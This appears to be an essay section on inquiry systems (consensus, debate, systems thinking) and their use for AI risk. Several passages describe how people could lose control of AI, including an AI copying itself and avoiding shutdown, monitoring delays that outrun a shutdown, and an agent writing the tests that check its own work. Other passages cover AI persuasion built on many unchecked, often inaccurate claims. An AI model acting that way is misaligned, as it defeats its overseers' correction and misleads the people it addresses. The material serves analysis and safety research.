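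These findings support Mason's version of the method, since the two camps at his company believed what they said. They are evidence against staging a debate in a group where everybody agrees, which is the kind of group where Mitroff and Turoff most wanted to uncover hidden assumptions. Sincere dissenters are hard to find in such a group, so an organiser would probably have to invite one from outside.

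Real disagreement also has drawbacks. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of working teams and found that those that disagreed more about their tasks tended to perform slightly worse, with a correlation of about −0.2. This does not contradict the experiments, because a failing project gives a team more to argue about. But colleagues may carry an argument into later meetings, whereas an experimenter can end it after an hour.

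### Problems with an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments need a way to grade the answers. In a prediction task the experimenter knows the formula, and in a business game the software calculates the score. *Uncovering hidden profiles* studies devil's advocacy in teams where each member has a unique clue that the team needs to find the best option. In such a hiring exercise, three managers might each know a different serious fault in the popular candidate, so the team would choose somebody else if it pooled its information. The experimenter planted the clues and can tell at once whether the team found them.

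A wicked problem has no answer key. If an experimenter asked groups what a city should do about street crime, someone would have to mark the proposals, and a marker who gave the most points for reducing burglaries would already have decided what the problem was. Experiments with business cases have a mild form of this difficulty because judges have to rate the recommendations, so the evidence that debate works better than consensus depends on agreement among the judges.

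Participants in the experiments also received the opposing view ready-made, as a typed counterplan. Much of the work in Mason's method is finding out what each camp assumes, and the participants skipped that part. So the results support debate on moderately difficult problems that already have two good plans. Mitroff's larger claim, that debate suits wicked problems best, could be true, but these studies hardly test it.

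### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

People sincerely hold very different views on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and no one can yet check who is right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side of the Persuasion Tournament materially changed the other's views in four months. Critics suggested that the two sides had barely engaged. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project in detail.

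The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

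Every participant estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
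| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to take the subject seriously. One participant went from 60 to 30 per cent partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely.

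Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The sceptics thought that many things would all have to go wrong, and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group thought that alignment is a difficult technical problem and that commercial pressure makes AI companies careless. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors was not the main issue either. The median sceptic put the probability of AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years at 1 per cent, while the median concerned participant put it at 32 per cent.

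### Looking for the questions that divide them

The organisers and participants suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and might change someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. They turned 33 of these into quick forecasts and studied a few at greater length. For each one, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did.

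To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much uncertainty each answer would remove. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ the crux, their measure is equivalent to

$$\frac{H(U) - \bigl[P(C)\,H(U\mid C) + P(\bar C)\,H(U\mid \bar C)\bigr]}{H(U)},\qquad H = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of catastrophe in each case. The result is 100 per cent for a crystal ball and zero for a question with no bearing on the matter. Take someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent and gives a crux a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, she would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if not, she would raise it to 29.7. This sounds like a big change, but it removes only about 5 per cent of her uncertainty. The best question for the typical participant did about this well for the concerned group and nearly twice as well for the sceptics.

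One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from AI tenfold, to 1 per cent. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

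Some popular topics, such as whether the American economy would grow by 4 per cent a year or whether the government would require tests before companies release AI models, made no difference to the median person in either group. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would learn most if well-known alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people expect those whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, though it could also be tribal loyalty.

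Arithmetic also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Since $P(U)\geq P(C)\,P(U\mid C)$,

$$P(C)\leq\frac{P(U)}{P(U\mid C)}.$$

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore give at most a 10 per cent chance to finding evidence that would raise her estimate to 1 per cent, and at most a 0.5 per cent chance to finding evidence that would raise it to 20 per cent. If she expected a good debate to persuade her, her estimate would already have to be higher. A consistent sceptic should predict that she will not converge with the other side in eight weeks, so a failure to converge is little evidence of whether the debate was good.

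The groups agreed on more than one would expect from the headline numbers. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also judged the long-term risk similarly. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned 40 per cent, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within a thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population. They differed on speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

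The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents. Mason would probably have listed these assumptions on the two halves of his display board. The project brought out assumptions, as a dialectical debate should, but it produced no synthesis.

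The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common these views are. It also had no control group, so nobody knows whether another format would have changed people's views more. Most of the cruxes run until 2030, and the short-range results of the earlier tournament do not favour either side.

Opponents may come closer to agreement on questions they can test sooner. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe two camps of psychologists who designed experiments together and whose views moved closer once they had the results. An experiment on perception takes weeks, and both sides can agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

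### When the better persuader wins

In dialectical debate, people trust the conclusion that comes out of an intense argument. An old objection is that persuasive people can win arguments even when they are wrong. AI has made this objection more serious. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were typing to a person or an AI system. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The table shows the average change in percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

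| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI increased the average donation per person by about 21p, and a conversation with a professional canvasser increased it by about 7p.

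AI seems to have won mainly by producing more text. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

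The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes earlier research from the same group, which found that extra training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but that models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. This is a serious problem for a debate, because a claim can survive if nobody has time to answer it. If a 14-minute conversation contains 37 claims and an opponent needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 74 minutes.

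Defenders of debate can reply that these conversations had only one advocate, and that an opponent with the same tools could point out the false claims. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested something close to this in 2024. Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and judges who could not read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they answered without help, and making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. But one debater always defended the right answer, and the judges could see which quotations came from the story. In a debate about AI risk, both sides may be wrong, and judges have no text to check them against.

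The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This is somewhat reassuring about public opinion, but it helps little when a council votes on the same evening as the debate.

Organisers can do more by changing the rules. A word limit would remove most of the advantage of saying more, since AI under such a limit only tied with the coached debaters. Mitroff and Turoff's rule that both sides must interpret the same data would also help, because neither side could introduce many new claims, but it would keep out new facts that are true. A council could instead ask both sides to submit their factual claims a week before the debate, so that someone has time to check them.

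## Systems thinking

The methods described so far all work within limits set at the start. An organiser chooses which experts to ask or which two plans to debate, and a modeller chooses the variables. In systems thinking, the inquirer treats these choices as part of the problem to be studied and keeps asking what they have left out. Singer developed the idea from the science of measurement, and it is easiest to follow there.

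### Readings that agree too well

Churchman begins with a man who wants to know whether a desk will fit into an alcove. He measures the alcove two or three times, perhaps has his wife measure it too, and gets the same answer to the nearest quarter of an inch. Expert consensus would treat the question as settled, but whether the agreement means anything depends on how the measuring tape and the object being measured behave.

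| | The tape keeps its length | The tape changes length |
|---|---|---|
| **The object keeps its length** | Readings agree | Readings differ |
| **The object changes length** | Readings differ | Readings may agree |

A mistake is hardest to notice when both change together. Suppose that a steel bar of length $L$ and the steel ruler beside it both warm by $\Delta T$ degrees. The bar grows by a factor of $1+\alpha\,\Delta T$, where $\alpha$ is a constant for steel, and the gaps between the ruler's marks grow by the same factor. The reading is therefore

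$$\frac{L(1+\alpha\,\Delta T)}{1+\alpha\,\Delta T}=L.$$

With $\alpha$ at about 12 millionths per degree, a two-metre bar that warms by 30 degrees grows by 0.72 millimetres, yet every observer still reads its length as two metres.

Singer's rule of measuring more finely whenever all the readings agree helps to choose between rival theories. Suppose one theory predicts a length of 1,200.2 millimetres, another predicts 1,200.4, and everyone reads 1,200 from a tape marked in millimetres. More readings from the tape would not favour either theory, but a reading accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would. The rule is not enough alone, since a finer steel ruler would not reveal that the steel bar had expanded with heat, because the ruler would have expanded too. To detect the expansion, the observers need a thermometer or a ruler made of a different material.

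### Sweeping in

Churchman says that when readings differ, the inquirer can revise the theory, adjust the readings or tolerate the inconsistency until more evidence arrives. Singer used the term "sweeping in" for bringing in variables from any science that might explain the difference.

Churchman's first example is an ammunition test. A factory fires a sample of bullets through a standard barrel and measures their speed, but the barrel wears, so later bullets come out more slowly. Suppose each shot lowers the speed by 0.5 metres per second. If the 41st bullet leaves at 780 metres per second, the tester adds $40\times 0.5=20$ and records 800, the speed it would have had from a new barrel.

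The missing variable can also be in the observer. In 1796 the head of the Greenwich observatory dismissed an assistant, David Kinnebrook, for timing stars crossing a wire in the telescope about 0.8 seconds later than he did. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel later found steady differences like this between skilled observers, so Kinnebrook may not have been careless. Astronomers had to include reaction time, which belongs to psychology, in their measurements. Correcting for it let them measure more finely, and they found that reaction time also depended on the brightness of the star, which gave them another variable to include.

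Singer listed the sciences from logic through physics and psychology to ethics, as places to look for an explanation. Churchman warns against working through the list in order. For example, if two laboratories get different results, it makes sense to check how each trained its staff before looking for an unknown physical effect.

### What the answer is for

This process never ends, so every answer is provisional. Singer wanted scientists to write that a thing "is to be taken as having property P plus or minus E" instead of writing that it "is" so. This wording turns a statement of fact into an instruction, which lets people ask whom it serves.

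Suppose engineers report that a bridge is to be taken as able to carry 40 tonnes, plus or minus 3. That is precise enough for a farmer with a 10-tonne trailer, but not for a haulier with a 39-tonne lorry. Although the bridge's strength does not depend on anybody's values, the amount of error the engineers should accept does, because it depends on what happens if they are wrong, and to whom. In Linstone and Turoff's book, Mitroff and Turoff conclude that every technical system has ethical assumptions behind it.

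Churchman finds "it works" too vague a test of a good measurement, because most American drivers would have said that the petrol engine worked well until they learned that it polluted the air. He makes all of humanity the client of inquiry, and Mitroff and Turoff add future generations.

The inquirer is also part of what needs explaining, as the astronomers were. Mitroff and Turoff imagine a Delphi in which the panellists help to design the questions and ask how their own values and psychology led them to their answers. They knew of no Delphi that had done this.

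### Directing the other four

Churchman's account of measurement uses three of the other inquiry systems. If a customer and a grocer disagree about the weight of a bag of sugar, they can go to a chemist with better scales and, finally, to the national standards laboratory. This works through expert consensus, because everyone has agreed to accept the laboratory's result. Correcting a measurement for heat or wear takes a formula, which is analytic modelling. When Singer tells observers with identical readings to look for a disagreement, he borrows from dialectical debate.

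Although systems thinking competes with the other four inquiry systems, the inquirer is also supposed to use it to decide which of them to use next and when the result is good enough for the purpose.

Several methods with similar names are much narrower than systems thinking. System dynamics, which Forrester invented and used for the World Model, simulates quantities that build up or run down and affect each other through feedback. It is a form of analytic modelling, because the results follow from equations once the modeller has chosen the variables. A systems thinker might well use such a model, but would also ask why the World Model had no prices in it. Engineering safety analysis is also narrow, because it starts from a fixed list of losses to prevent. Touzet and colleagues review its best-known systems version alongside fault trees and other standard tools for modelling risk.

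### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous gas, over the city. *Bhopal and the Global Movement on Process Safety* (Gupta, 2004) reports about 4,000 immediate deaths, more than 16,000 later ones and over 200,000 people with lifelong injuries. Official death counts are lower. Mitroff and Linstone made the disaster their first application of systems thinking in *The Unbounded Mind*.

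An inquiry into the equipment alone finds several problems. Water got into the tank and started a reaction that heated the contents until they burst out through a vent. The refrigeration unit meant to cool the tank was off. The scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and the flare tower meant to burn it was out of service for repairs. The table shows what each wider inquiry adds.

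| What the inquirer brings in | What it adds to the explanation | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The plant was losing money, and managers had cut staff, training and maintenance | Protect safety spending when profits fall |
| Regulation | The state had few factory inspectors, and those in Bhopal knew little about chemical hazards | Hire specialists who can close a plant |
| Settlement | Thousands of poor families lived beside the fence, and the state had recently given many of them legal title to the land | Keep housing and dangerous plants apart |
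| Individual people | A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had warned of a disaster in print since 1982, while residents did not know what to do in a leak | Investigate warnings and hold drills |

People still dispute how the water got in. Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the Indian firm running the plant, blamed sabotage by a worker, while others blamed a botched attempt to wash out pipes. Investigators looking only at the equipment could argue about this for years, but the wider findings matter on both accounts, because a saboteur would have done far less harm if the safety equipment had been running and nobody had lived next to the fence.

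The wider inquiry also explains why so many safeguards were out of use on the same night, which would have been almost impossible if they had failed independently. A plant that is saving money will neglect all of them at once. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* adds that the parties had unequal power. Companies had the money and expertise, governments in poor countries relied on them for development, and trade unions worried about jobs as well as health.

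However, the narrow inquiry may have produced the best single remedy. Methyl isocyanate was only an intermediate in making the pesticide, and the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that the plant did not need to store tonnes of it. A chemical engineer could have worked this out without studying land titles or the state's inspectors. The wider inquiry is more useful for explaining why nobody acted on such advice.

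Most of these connections are also easier to see afterwards. The management scholar Paul Shrivastava held that the Bhopal disaster was predictable and preventable, and that company and government policies had led to it. A Los Angeles Times review of his book (1987) noted that he had "the comfortable advantage of hindsight". Systems thinking can also follow events forwards, past the point where the gas stopped and an inquiry into the tank would have ended. Shrivastava's *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis* treats the leak as the start of a long crisis for the residents, the Indian authorities and Union Carbide, each with its own recovery.

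### When every part works

Engineers have turned one part of this thinking into a procedure called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for accidents in which no component breaks. STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller must keep a process within safe limits and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists people, teams, computer programs and AI agents among the possible controllers.

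The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Then they ask how each command could be unsafe. A command to open the doors of a train, for instance, is unsafe if the driver fails to give it during a fire, gives it while the train is moving, gives it before the train has reached the platform, or cancels it while people are still getting off. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these cases.

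Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the method to look for ways people could lose control of AI. They stress that AI systems could cause harm even if every one of them operates exactly as its developers trained it to. Their study covers a simple arrangement with one controller and leaves systems with many AI agents, or with AI that improves itself, to later work. They call it an open question whether the method would work for AI at or above human level.

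*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. The company is based on what real developers have published. The paper defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

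One of the hazards they found is delay. Staff can stop the agent in time only if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Suppose the monitoring software takes 30 minutes to flag a problem, the staff on duty take 20 minutes to decide, and the off switch takes one minute. If a faulty change starts doing damage after 40 minutes, the shutdown will come 11 minutes too late, even though everyone has met their targets and the switch works. Tests of the AI model alone would not reveal this problem. The company could fix it by holding back each change until the monitoring result arrives, without improving any of the parts.

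Another hazard is that safeguards can weaken gradually. Managers grant a few exceptions to the rules, engineers turn off alarms that have never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the agent writes more code. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all of them come from the same pressure to save time, so the safeguards weaken together, as they did at Bhopal. The agent may also write many of the tests that people use to check its later work, and its errors could then become part of the standard for judging that work.

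Carlucci and colleagues also looked for gaps in the companies' published safety plans. They found a named role with the authority to expand the use of an AI system, but none with the authority to reduce it. Such a role may exist inside the companies, since the plans describe only how the work is meant to go. Without internal records, Carlucci and colleagues could not say how likely or serious the hazards they identified are, and they did not try to rank them. The method behind their finding on drift, one of three they used, also assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the safeguards, which many AI safety researchers would not accept.

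### Lessons from older disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the organisation and less on the machinery. AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases, and the title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. The paper draws six lessons from disasters including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argues that AI developers have not learned them. The lessons are that organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame.

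Silicon Valley Bank is their clearest case of suppressed bad news. When its risk staff found in a test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank badly, the bank changed the assumptions in its model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen. They give the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018 as an example of misplaced blame. The software failed to recognise the victim, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help.

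Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they treat these patterns as causes. They chose organisations that had disasters, but plenty of others rush, chase growth and dislike bad news without having one. Measuring how much rushing raises the risk would require comparing accident rates at hurried and unhurried organisations. Chernobyl is also an awkward example of an accident without a faulty part, because the design of the reactor's control rods could make power surge just as operators tried to shut it down. Whether that counts as a bad part or a bad interaction depends on how one divides the reactor into parts.

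Their remedies do more than appoint an official critic, because a critic also needs information, protection and some power over the decision. They cite the "error budget" at large internet companies, where managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate and delay new features once a service exceeds it. Senior managers can usually overrule the delay, but the companies deliberately make this difficult.

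### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Systems thinking also changes what people count as an existential risk from AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes a catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived.

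Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-written propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals can break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has destroyed many jobs. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what is happening, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

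A simple model shows why it could be a mistake to assess such harms one at a time. Let $R$ be society's resilience, and suppose that the chance of a shock too big to survive in any year is

$$P=e^{-R}.$$

At $R=8$ the chance is 0.03 per cent. If one problem lowers $R$ by 0.8, the chance rises to about 0.07 per cent, which a government might reasonably ignore. Five such problems lower $R$ to 4 and raise the chance to 1.8 per cent, 55 times the original. Yet five separate committees could each correctly report that their own problem only roughly doubles a tiny risk.

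The model assumes that the damage adds up and that nobody repairs it, which an opponent of the hypothesis would dispute. Societies adapt to fraud, propaganda and unemployment, and past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could become global, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the survivors could never rebuild, which the hypothesis also requires.

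Critics may also say that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is realistic, and proposes monitoring for early warnings and testing the hypothesis with system dynamics simulations. Being realistic does not make the hypothesis testable, but monitoring could. For example, the hypothesis would look less plausible if power grids, banks and elections recovered from AI-related disruptions as quickly in 2035 as they do now.

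The two kinds of risk call for different policies. The risk of a decisive catastrophe would justify central control of the most advanced AI, somewhat like the control of nuclear materials. The risk of an accumulative one would need many bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find. A government that drew its system boundary around superintelligence alone would have no reason to set up these bodies.

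### Cost, stopping and breadth

Mitroff and Turoff defend the high cost of such broad inquiry by arguing that people can no longer afford large technical projects that ignore ethics, so they may have to pay it. This does not help an inquirer with a fixed budget. A better pragmatist reply is to widen an inquiry only where the result might change what people do. If a £20,000 study has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would cost £1 million, it is worth up to £50,000. Some widening also costs almost nothing, such as walking round the fence at Bhopal to find out who lived beside it.

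There is little evidence on whether the extra breadth improves results. For *A Method For Developing Churchmanian Knowledge Management Systems*, Linden (2010) built a website based on Singer's principles where people could describe problems with Florida's native plants and suggest solutions. Interviews suggested that the site helped users consider the ethical side of what they knew. The study did not test whether the site led to better solutions than an ordinary method would have.

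The lack of a stopping rule troubles pragmatists less. Mitroff and Turoff say that the inquirer never gives a final answer but can give a specific one at any time. The man with the desk can stop measuring when more precision would not change his decision. If the desk is 150 centimetres wide and the alcove is 150.6, plus or minus 0.3, he can buy it. If the alcove is 150.2, plus or minus 0.3, he should measure again. This works well for uncertainties he knows about, but he could still overlook others, such as whether the desk fits through the door.

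A more serious criticism is that systems thinkers reach conclusions too broad to be wrong. Someone who can always add another variable can save any favourite theory, as ancient astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding circles to the paths of the planets. Similarly, a formula with ten adjustable numbers can fit any ten readings exactly. Churchman recognises this danger but answers only that no single part of an inquiry should have final authority.

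The pragmatists' own theory of truth gives them a stronger reply. If the meaning of an idea lies in the difference it makes in practice, then a conclusion that fits every outcome, such as "everything is connected", has no content. An inquirer who adds a new variable should therefore say what else it predicts. Bessel's correction passes this test, because astronomers could measure two observers' reactions to the same star and then predict how far apart their next timings would be.

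### Who draws the boundary

No inquiry can include everything, so someone has to set its boundary, and that person has power over everyone left outside. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist who studied under Churchman, focused on this problem in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). He argued that experts have no special authority on where the boundary should go, because the choice depends on values as well as facts. Midgley's *Systemic Intervention* (2000) also discusses boundaries together with the politics of social exclusion.

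Ulrich wrote twelve questions to make such choices explicit. They include who benefits from a plan, who controls the resources, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for people who are affected but have no say. He asks each question twice, first about how things are and then about how they ought to be. At Bhopal, nobody spoke for the families who lived beside the fence, and almost everyone would agree that somebody should have.

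The AI studies above also draw boundaries. Carlucci and colleagues draw theirs around the company, so they list only its losses, such as stolen secrets or losing control of its own software. They acknowledge that this seems to understate the stakes and that deaths or a loss of human control over the planet would be losses for society, but they think including these would make the analysis too vague to use. That is a fair reason, but it means a company could pass such an analysis while endangering outsiders.

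Kroll and colleagues set aside existential risk from hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts from the harms of systems already in use. Someone who fears extinction could object that this excludes the largest possible loss, and that it relies on a judgement about probability that the disasters Kroll and colleagues discuss cannot support. None of those disasters involved a technology that might resist correction.

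Pragmatists reply to Ulrich that more people should draw the boundary. In Churchman's ideal, the same people design an inquiry, make its decisions and are served by it. He measures progress by how close an inquiry comes to this ideal, though he admits that nobody will reach it. Current AI practice seems far from it. A study that Kroll and colleagues cite found that American AI companies mostly consult outsiders late in development, look for comments with commercial value and rarely include people who do not use a product but are affected by it. A company could consult these people before it sets the boundary, but it would still choose whom to consult.

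## Objections to the classification

Critics can ask what Churchman and Mitroff left out of their classification, what they combined, and why they placed the system they favoured last and ranked it highest. Some of these objections count against the five systems as a theory of knowledge but matter little to someone who only wants a list of questions to ask.

### Locke, Kant and Hegel

Mitroff has presented the five systems as ways of knowing recognised in the history of Western philosophy. That history is weak support for the list if the philosophers did not hold the views named after them, and three of the systems poorly match the views of their namesakes.

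Expert consensus, the "Lockean" system, relies on agreement between people. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke warned against this, because trusting the opinions of those around us would give people good reason to be Muslims in Turkey, Catholics in Spain and Lutherans in Sweden. He defined knowledge as the perception of agreement between ideas, such as the idea of a triangle and the idea of angles that add up to two right angles. But he allowed that the number and skill of witnesses make a report more probable, so the label has some basis.

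The classification uses Kant's name for building several models, although he thought that all human beings shape their experience with the same forms of space and time and the same twelve categories. His name would fit dialectical debate better. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he set opposed proofs side by side, under the headings "thesis" and "antithesis", much as Mason later did with assumptions on his display board. One pair of proofs concerned whether the world had a beginning in time. Kant concluded that both sides were wrong because both assumed that the world as a whole is a thing whose age could be settled.

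Hegel rarely used the formula of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. J. G. Fichte had used the terms before him, and Heinrich Chalybäus made the formula popular as a summary of Hegel's thought in 1837. A consultant who looks for two rival camps is doing something different from Hegel's *Science of Logic*, where difficulties arise within a concept without any opponent. For example, someone who tries to think of pure being, with no qualities at all, ends up thinking of nothing.

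Churchman's defenders can reply that he was designing systems rather than writing history, and that a design can work whichever philosopher it is named after. This is a good answer, and Mitroff's plainer labels avoid the problem altogether. But without the philosophers, the list can no longer draw authority from them, so it has to be judged on how well it sorts the ways people justify their claims.

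### Overlaps and gaps

A classification should give every case one place. Some ways of justifying a claim fit several of the five systems, and others fit none.

Courtney and colleagues describe the Lockean system as both experimental and consensual, which puts controlled trials in the same category as expert agreement. The two can conflict, as they did over stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s most specialists blamed acid and stress, while two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, blamed a bacterium. Trials later showed that ulcers seldom came back once antibiotics had killed it. Because the specialists' opinion and the trials both belong to the Lockean system, the classification cannot explain why the trials were better evidence. They were better because they compared similar patients who did and did not get the treatment, and that would have been a good reason to trust them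 even before any specialist accepted the result.

If the trials are Lockean because the doctors running them had to agree on which ulcers had healed, then all five systems are Lockean. Mathematicians also have to agree that a proof is valid, and the audience of a debate has to agree on which assumptions it exposed.

The third system overlaps with the first two. Courtney and colleagues call it a mixture of them, with an "executive routine" that switches off models whose results are unsatisfactory. If the routine leaves only one model running, the inquirer has a single formula that fits the data. Mitroff and Turoff would want the inquirer to keep the other models and learn from their differences.

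Scored forecasting has no obvious place. Suppose that a forecaster gives event $i$ a probability $p_i$, and that $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. After $N$ events, the forecaster's Brier score is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

and a lower score is better. If a panel gives each of ten events a 60 per cent chance, a lone dissenter gives each 90 per cent, and nine of them happen, the panel scores 0.18 and the dissenter 0.09. People then have a reason to listen to the dissenter next time, and it has nothing to do with agreement, proof or surviving a debate. A pragmatist might claim track records for systems thinking, since they show what works. But the guarantor of that system is breadth, and a forecaster can earn an excellent score with a narrow method.

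Bayesian updating fits more than one of the five systems. Its theorems belong to analytic modelling, but the two councillors who disagreed about the bus route could both use it in a dialectical debate. It can also combine models. If two models start out equally plausible and give the observed data probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, Bayes' rule gives them weights of 75 and 25 per cent, which the inquirer can use to average their forecasts. Linstone's three perspectives lack such a rule for combining views, although this one works only for models that assign probabilities to the same data.

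Linstone was aware of at least one gap in the classification. *The Multiple Perspective Concept* (Linstone, 1981) lists a sixth system, named after the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in which reality consists of the assumptions that people currently share about a particular situation. This system differs from expert consensus because agreement can change the situation itself, whereas observers who agree about a falling stone have no effect on the stone. For example, if fifty thousand depositors all believe that their bank is about to fail, they can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

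A sixth system means that an inquirer who has tried all five may still have missed something. It does not refute Mitroff and Turoff, because they never claimed that their list was complete.

### The fifth system as judge and winner

The argument against putting systems thinking at the top has three premises:

1. Nobody can rank the systems without a standard.
2. Systems thinking comes first by the standard of how well a system copes with whole problems, ethics included.
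3. That standard is systems thinking's own idea of good inquiry.

The ranking is circular, so it gives no independent reason to prefer systems thinking. If the systems were ranked by agreement instead, the best would be whichever one most experts on method voted for. In his foreword to Linden and colleagues, Mason calls Singer's school "more robust" than the other four because it draws on the strengths of each, but that is a virtue only to someone who already values breadth.

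One reply is that every system has to be defended by its own standards, so systems thinking is no worse off than the rest. This is true, but it gives no reason to rank systems thinking above the others. A more promising reply is that systems thinking can direct the other systems without being better than they are. A football manager chooses the team without being its best player, and Linstone suggests a similar role when he calls the Singerian system a "meta-inquiring system". Somebody has to decide whether to commission a model or hold a debate, and making that decision is different work from modelling or debating.

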